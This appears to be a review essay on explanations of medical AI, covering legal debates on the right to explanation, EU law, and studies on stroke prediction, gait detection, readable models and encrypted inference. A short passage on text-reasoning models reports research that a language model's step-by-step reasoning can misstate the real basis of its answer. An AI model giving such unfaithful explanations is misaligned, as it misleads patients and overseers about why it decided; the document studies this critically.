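| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and explanation | 88.5% |

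Accuracy was 0.8 points higher with the explanation, or about seven of 875 readings, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether the maps helped surgeons spot the AI's mistakes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study that addresses the question more directly by deliberately varying whether the advice clinicians received was correct. Clinicians scored higher with explanations on a measure that counted both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This is evidence against applying the legal argument unchanged to medicine, although a combined measure can improve just because people accept more correct advice. The review also lists this study among three in which people sometimes relied too much on AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

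Other reviews give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied influences, including explainability, and found that the most consistent effects came from whether the AI was correct and from clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI. None of these findings concerns advice that is worse for one group of patients than for another, so they don't show whether explanations help doctors catch biased advice.

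The law could instead require the doctor to give reasons. If she has to record why she followed or overrode a risk score, she faces the same pressures as any other official who must justify a decision, and it doesn't matter that those pressures have no effect on the model.

Informed consent fits the argument even less well. Before a procedure, a doctor must give the patient relevant information that she can understand. *Lost in Translation* presents this duty as the clearest example in private law of explanations that respect autonomy. It cites research in which patients' capacity to give fully informed consent depended partly on how well the doctor explained the procedure and its risks. Because the patient who receives the explanation also makes the decision, explaining an AI recommendation to her can change what happens even if it doesn't affect the model.

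That makes a misleading explanation more serious. Suppose a program recommends surgery because of a quirk in its training data and then gives a fluent medical explanation. The patient may agree to an operation she would have refused if she had known the real reason for the recommendation.

### Models that reason in text before answering

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues write that prediction algorithms do not use the explanations generated for their predictions. This is true of a stroke model whose developers calculate SHAP scores afterward, but the claim as stated is not true of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new piece of text these models produce depends on the text before it, so the written reasoning is an input to the answer and can change it.

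However, the same paper cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent the real reason for its prediction. For example, a chatbot might explain its answer by discussing a patient's symptoms when the answer was actually based on her age. Turpin and colleagues tested models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their result shows that such a mismatch is possible but not how common it is now.

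The legal argument therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that written reasoning can improve a model's answer by giving it intermediate steps to work from. An official's reasons improve her decision partly because she expects other people to read and criticize them, and a model's use of its own text doesn't create that pressure. A patient who receives the text also can't assume that it is an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

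### The case for contesting decisions

In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) defend the right to explanation when AI assists judges, starting from the value of contesting a decision. A challenge can correct an error, which matters more with AI because one faulty program can repeat its error across many cases. The commercial program that ranked patients by the cost of their care had this kind of fault. Contesting a decision can also be valuable when it doesn't change the outcome, because it treats the person as an equal whose view deserves a hearing.

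On this view, a useful explanation concerns the particular case, makes sense to an ordinary person, and is faithful, meaning that it matches how the system reached its output. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that unfaithful explanations could become "procedural sedatives", which make people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues have a very similar fear about authority, but they want regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar would keep it and demand systems that can satisfy it, even if those systems are somewhat less accurate. They acknowledge that many people lack the money, time or knowledge to use an explanation, and call it only a first step.

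Another defense of explanations is that requiring them to be faithful applies a double standard. The argument is that human judges don't reveal their real motives either, and people contest the reasons judges write down, so a plausible approximation might be good enough for a machine too.

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that the law can require more explanation for a sufficiently simple model's decisions than for a person's. People often can't know their own motives, so the law can't reasonably require them to report those motives. With a simple model, however, it is possible to see exactly how the inputs produced the output. Babic and Cohen object to explanations constructed after the fact for models too complex to interpret, because such explanations aren't unique and needn't give the actual grounds for the decision.

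They illustrate the problem with an invented law school that uses a neural network, a complex kind of model, to admit students based on test scores and college grades. A common explanation method called LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behavior near a given case. One formula works well for average applicants but implies that an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of only about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. LIME can fit a new formula for each applicant, but applicants then get different explanations of the same system. A patient who wanted to know how far to lower her blood pressure to leave a high-risk category could be misled in the same way.

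In Babic and Cohen's medical example, kidneys are scarce and a program gives a patient low priority for a transplant. An after-the-fact explanation names age and gender as important factors, so the patient or a civil society group wants to condemn the program as sexist. But gender may not have been important to the ranking. After-the-fact explanations can therefore wrongly suggest discrimination, and they can also hide real discrimination.

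Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read directly, but they don't want the law to require them everywhere. In their law school example, the readable model makes nine mistakes on 150 applicants and the neural network makes six. A similar gap in medicine would mean more wrong diagnoses from the readable model, and a patient might reasonably choose the more accurate one instead.

### The right to explanation in EU law

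EU law now contains two rights to explanation, but neither clearly covers the ordinary medical case in which a doctor consults a diagnostic model and then makes her own decision.

The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law of 2016. Scholars disagreed for years about whether the regulation contained such a right. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the right in 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and said its main purpose is to let people contest decisions. The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the court ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a medical score that staff follow almost automatically might also count.

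Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It entitles the affected person to a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision affects her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 covers only high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The medical entries include deciding who is eligible for public health care, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance. Software that reads scans is normally a medical device, and the Act regulates high-risk medical devices by a separate route that Article 86 doesn't cover.

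The starting date of Article 86's right to an explanation is uncertain. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2, 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2028 for Annex I products, which include medical devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a hospital could object that the right covers no systems until those rules apply. A patient can invoke it with more confidence from December 2, 2027.

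### What could replace explanations

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that their case against explanations "does not yet provide an alternative solution", but *Lost in Translation* suggests some directions. Regulators could examine a system directly, including its data and life cycle, and act against manipulative explanations. Schools and governments could teach people about the risk of manipulation, as they already do with cybersecurity. The article also recommends further research on explanations, with more attention to the purposes that reasons serve in law.

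Direct examination suits problems that show up across many cases, such as a model that misses more strokes in one group of patients than in another. It is less useful to a single patient who wants to challenge a refusal of care, because she would still need to know why she was refused.

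## What studies on health data show about validation, fairness and privacy

Gilad-Bachrach and his co-authors have examined models directly by running them on many cases and counting the mistakes. The models used data from internet searches, wrist sensors and blood tests. The wrist-sensor study reports errors separately for people with and without Parkinson's disease, but none of the studies compares patients by sex, ethnicity or income.

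### Signs of an impending stroke in internet searches

Common risk calculators estimate a person's chance of a stroke or similar event over roughly the next ten years. In *Detecting Impending Stroke From Cognitive Traits Evident in Internet Searches* (2021), Shaklai, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues looked for a warning weeks or days ahead. Hidden disease of the brain's blood vessels often precedes a stroke and can slightly impair thinking and movement, so they tested whether people search the internet differently before a stroke.

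They used two years of US searches on Microsoft's Bing, starting in July 2017. They had no medical records, so they looked for people who had typed a phrase such as "I had a stroke" after 1 to 10 days without searching, and found 285. They assumed that the break was a hospital stay and that the stroke happened at the start of it. The 1,195 controls were people aged 60 or over. Some were a random sample of their age group, and others had searched for one of nine topics, such as depression, high blood pressure or surgery.

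The features describe how a person searched, including the number of words per query, spelling corrections, repeated queries and how common each query was among all users. The model also used the ratio of each feature to the same person's value ten days earlier, so it could detect changes in that person's habits. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers tested it on people left out of training.

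The model separated stroke users from every control group with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.985. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random stroke user than to a random control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of controls, the model identified more than 80% of the stroke users.

A second test gives a better idea of how much of this came from the approaching stroke. Shaklai and colleagues compared stroke users' searches in the last 14 days before the presumed stroke with their searches from at least 120 days before it. The AUC was about 0.8. Traits that stay the same over those months can't help in this test, so lasting differences between the stroke users and the controls probably contributed to the much higher figure in the main test. For example, 32.2% of the stroke users had searched for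 a risk factor such as diabetes before the presumed stroke, compared with 4.3% of controls aged 60 or over. Age may have helped too, because the controls had to be at least 60 and Shaklai and colleagues mention no such limit for the stroke users.

Shaklai and colleagues also tried the model on people aged 60 or over who used Bing a year later. Too few of them mentioned having had a stroke, so the researchers tested whether the model could predict who would ask about strokes repeatedly. They report good accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the model predicts strokes, because someone whose spouse has had a stroke may also ask about it many times.

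Shaklai and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clinical proof of any stroke and missed everyone who died, was too disabled to search again or never mentioned the stroke. They call for validation against real diagnoses. A later review, *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, places the study in an Israeli health care setting, which makes it sound more clinical than it was.

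An ethics board at the Technion, an Israeli university, approved the study, and the data identified users only by anonymous codes. The researchers propose that, in practice, people at risk could consent to continuous monitoring, which would run in the background like antivirus software.

### How many stroke alarms would be false

A false-positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 people who are not about to have a stroke. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many people are about to have a stroke. In the study, 19% of the participants were stroke users. Catching 80% of them and flagging 1% of the controls would produce 228 true alarms and 12 false ones, so only 5% of alarms would be false.

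Strokes are far rarer in the general population. The study does not report how many people have a stroke within a given warning period, so the table uses three assumed rates.

| Strokes per 100,000 people in the warning period | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 55% |

Most alarms are false unless more than about 1.2% of the monitored people will have a stroke in the period. Continuous monitoring could make this worse, because each time a person is scored there is another chance of a false alarm. Shaklai and colleagues suggest paying attention to whether a signal persists and grows, which might reduce the problem, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for such a rule.

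False alarms might also be more common in some groups than in others. Spelling mistakes were among the model's most important features, and people who have dyslexia or search in a second language may make many of them throughout their lives. Comparing each person's searches with their own earlier ones could correct for this, but the study doesn't test whether it does. It compares the same 285 stroke users with controls of different ages and illnesses, so it can't show whether the model misses more strokes in women than in men. It also covers only people who searched nearly every day, a serious limitation for a laboratory that wants its technology to reach everyone.

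### Detecting walking in people with Parkinson's disease

How older people walk in daily life can help predict falls and other health problems. Wrist sensors are convenient for recording walking, but hands also move when people wash dishes or brush their teeth. According to *Self-supervised learning of wrist-worn daily living accelerometer data improves the automated detection*, the analysis tools in many commercial devices focus almost entirely on healthy younger adults.

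Gilad-Bachrach co-wrote *Gait Detection from a Wrist-Worn Sensor Using Machine Learning Methods* (Brand, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), a study of 12 older adults without Parkinson's disease and 18 people with it. Participants wore a wrist sensor for up to 10 days. They also wore one on the lower back, where walking is much easier to recognize. The researchers treated the lower-back sensor's results as correct and counted only walks of at least six seconds.

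The researchers compared five detection methods, training each one separately for each group and testing it on participants left out of the training data. They also used public recordings of 32 healthy adults with an average age of 39. A deep neural network did best overall.

| Best model's results | Healthy adults | Older adults | People with Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking that it detected | 83.8% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
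| Other activity that it wrongly labeled as walking | 1.6% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| Share of labeled walking that was real (precision) | 90.9% | 61.4% | 40.9% |

The model detected slightly more of the walking in people with Parkinson's than in the other older adults, but it mislabeled other activity as walking about three times as often. Its overall accuracy was above 91% in every group, but accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because people spend most of the day not walking, so a program that never detected walking would also score well.

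This is the closest these studies come to comparing groups, but each group had its own model, so it doesn't test whether one model is fair to different groups. With 12 and 18 participants, a few unusual people could account for much of the difference. The healthy adults did set activities in a controlled study, so their better results reflect easier conditions as well as youth and health. Brand and colleagues don't report results by sex, and such a comparison would mean little with only three men among the older adults without Parkinson's.

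They also tested whether the model could track how much people walk each day, using a stricter threshold to reduce false detections. The correlation with the back sensor was 0.95 for older adults and 0.85 for people with Parkinson's. An older method based on fixed rules had correlations of 0.80 and 0.37, so the choice of method matters much more for the Parkinson's group. Correlation doesn't measure whether the number of minutes is right, because a detector that reported twice everyone's actual walking time would still have a perfect correlation.

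*Quantifying arm swing in Parkinson's disease* describes how a biased walking detector could distort a medical measurement. Parkinson's often reduces arm swing. If a detector misses walks with little arm swing, the average over the remaining walks is too high, and the patient seems healthier than she is. The paper's own detector was no worse at finding walking in people with Parkinson's than in people without it.

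Brand and colleagues ask for larger and more varied samples and note that their six-second minimum leaves out many short walks. They will share the data on request, subject to ethical approval.

### Models that people can read

Gilad-Bachrach has helped build models of the readable kind that Babic and Cohen prefer. These models extend generalized additive models, which compute a prediction as

$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k f_k(x_k)\Bigr).$$

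Each function $f_k$ converts one feature into a number of points, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A doctor can plot $f_k$ for blood pressure and see how many points each reading adds.

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, adapted the idea to graphs, which are sets of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. An extra function sets how an item's influence on another depends on the distance between them. The model was the best or second-best on 9 of 13 standard tasks, which included classifying molecules and sorting scientific papers by topic but did not involve patients.

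According to the paper, users can inspect the plots for bias, and explanations of single cases may not be enough to verify fairness. In a medical model, a plot would show whether being a woman directly lowered the estimated risk, but not how many strokes the model misses in women, which depends on the patients as well as the formula.

In *Identifying Critical Phases for Disease Onset with Sparse Haematological Biomarkers*, Zerio, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues (2025) used three routine blood tests to look for early signs of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. They wrote that their model was not yet good enough for practical use. Gilad-Bachrach was not an author of that paper, but he co-wrote the follow-up, *SuperMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), which used 17 tests and many more patients.

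Patients have blood tests at irregular times, and many models handle this by filling in estimates for the missing dates. SuperMAN uses only the real measurements and the time between them. In its most readable form, the points from one type of test are

$$\sum_j\sum_w \rho(t_w-t_j)\,\psi(x_w),$$

where $x_w$ is the result of measurement $w$, $\psi$ converts it into points, and $\rho$ weights it by the time separating it from measurement $j$. The model adds up the points from all the tests. Its explanations are therefore faithful in the sense the legal scholars want, because the reported contributions are the numbers it actually adds.

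Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested SuperMAN on Danish records of 8,567 people who later developed Crohn's disease and 8,567 who did not. They scored models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes what share of flagged people are real cases as a model finds more of the cases. Guessing would score about 50 on this data. SuperMAN scored 83.93, and the best of eight other models scored 83.36.

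That version was less readable than one without groups, because it combined related tests, such as six white blood cell counts, and could give a score only to each group as a whole. When every test had its own score, the result fell to 79.66, below four of the less readable models. The researchers prove that grouping lets the model represent more patterns, but three of the five groupings they tried gave worse results than no grouping.

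They also report that SuperMAN had the lowest calibration error, the typical gap between estimated risk and actual frequency. But the reported errors can't all be fractions, because SuperMAN's is 0.028 while those of four other models are between 2.16 and 3.32. If those four are percentages, two of the models did better than SuperMAN, with errors of 2.16% and 2.40% against its 2.8%.

Half the people in the study developed Crohn's disease, so even a model well calibrated on them would greatly overestimate the risk among ordinary patients, few of whom develop it. The researchers tested the model on a random tenth of the same Danish data, not on patients from another country or a later period, and they don't report results by sex or ethnicity.

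SuperMAN also predicted which of 11,988 intensive care patients would stay longer than 72 hours. It scored 97.41 against 97.00 for the next best model, but about 93% of the patients stayed that long, so guessing would score about 93. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, describe essentially the same method and report an AUC of 0.766 for predicting death in the hospital, against 0.725 for the next best model. They used the same dataset, but the SuperMAN paper describes its task on that dataset inconsistently, as predicting length of stay in one passage and death in another. The AUC may therefore refer to either outcome, and needs checking before anyone relies on it.

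### Labor induction

Harel's doctoral project on voluntary induction of labor addresses a causal question that prediction alone can't answer. Women who choose induction may differ in age or health from those who wait, and those factors, rather than the induction, could explain any difference in how their births go. The 2023–24 description from the Initiative for Responsible AI in Medicine includes no results, and a PubMed search found no published study.

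### Predictions on encrypted data

Gilad-Bachrach's work on encryption dates mostly from his years at Microsoft. dblp lists *CryptoNets*, a 2016 paper with five co-authors on applying neural networks to encrypted data, and a 2019 successor with Alon Brutzkus and Oren Elisha, *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference*. Both use homomorphic encryption. A hospital encrypts a patient's features with a secret key and sends them to a company. The company runs its model on the encrypted features and returns an encrypted prediction that only the hospital can decrypt.

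A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. The hospital chooses a secret number, 1,000,003. To encrypt 7, it adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the secret number:

$$7+300+41\times 1{,}000{,}003=41{,}000{,}430.$$

In the same way, it encrypts 5 as $5+200+58\times 1{,}000{,}003=58{,}000{,}379$. The company adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 99,000,809. The hospital divides the sum by its secret number, which leaves a remainder of 512, and the last two digits are the answer, 12. The company can also multiply the encrypted numbers. Their product leaves a remainder of 62,935, and the last two digits are the answer, 35.

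The random part grows with each multiplication, and has gone from the hundreds to the tens of thousands. If the company multiplies by the encrypted 7 again, the random part becomes larger than the secret number, and the hospital decrypts a wrong answer. Real systems use much more secure mathematics but have a similar limit. They can allow more multiplications in a row, but this makes the encrypted data larger and the computing slower.

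Neural networks normally set negative values to zero at each layer, which requires checking whether a number is negative. The company can't check this on encrypted data, and no combination of additions and multiplications gives exactly the same result. Designers can use a substitute such as squaring, but squaring treats −3 and 3 alike, so they have to train the network with the new operation from the start. They also need to keep the number of layers small.

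The title of *CryptoNets* mentions high throughput, meaning many predictions per hour, while its successor's title mentions low latency, meaning a short wait for each prediction. High throughput is what a hospital needs to score all its patients overnight, but a doctor with a patient in front of her needs low latency.

Encryption of this kind doesn't protect the records from a break-in at the hospital, which holds the key, or stop a model from revealing something about the people whose records trained it. It also has no effect on bias, because an encrypted model makes the same mistakes as an unencrypted one with the same operations. It can make bias harder to find, because the company sees neither the patients' features nor its own predictions. The hospital would have to compare the groups itself.

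### Measuring group fairness in these models

None of these papers measures fairness between patient groups, though Gilad-Bachrach may have done so in other work. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. All but two of the metrics compare groups, but only 19 were designed for health care, and only one measures whether a model is useful in the clinic.

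The review recommends comparing the AUC between groups to see whether a model ranks patients equally well in each. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so the AUC for women would stay the same if the model halved every woman's estimated risk. Researchers would also need to check calibration within each group.

The one measure of clinical usefulness is net benefit, calculated separately for each group. It counts the cases a model catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Suppose doctors would accept 20 false alarms to catch one stroke. With 100 strokes per 100,000 people, the search-based model would catch 80 and raise 999 false alarms. Each false alarm counts as one-twentieth of a caught stroke, so the penalty is about 50 and the net benefit is 30. In a group where the model caught only 40 strokes with the same number of false alarms, the net benefit would be −10, and that group would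 be better off without the model.

Matos and colleagues also warn that measures based on a model's errors depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate. This is a serious problem for the stroke study, which counts only people who survived, went back to Bing and mentioned their stroke. If people in one group are less likely to do all three, the model could miss the same share of recorded strokes in each group but still miss many more of that group's actual strokes. This is less of a problem for the walking study because its outcomes come from a second sensor, although that sensor would also have to work equally well in both groups.

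Sample size is the other obstacle. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 290 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 20% of cases are missed in one group and 30% in the other. The stroke study had only 285 users with stroke in total. The Crohn's data are more promising because the tenth set aside for testing includes roughly 850 people who developed the disease. If about half of them are women, the researchers could compare miss rates by sex with the data they already have. They would probably need more patients to compare small ethnic groups.
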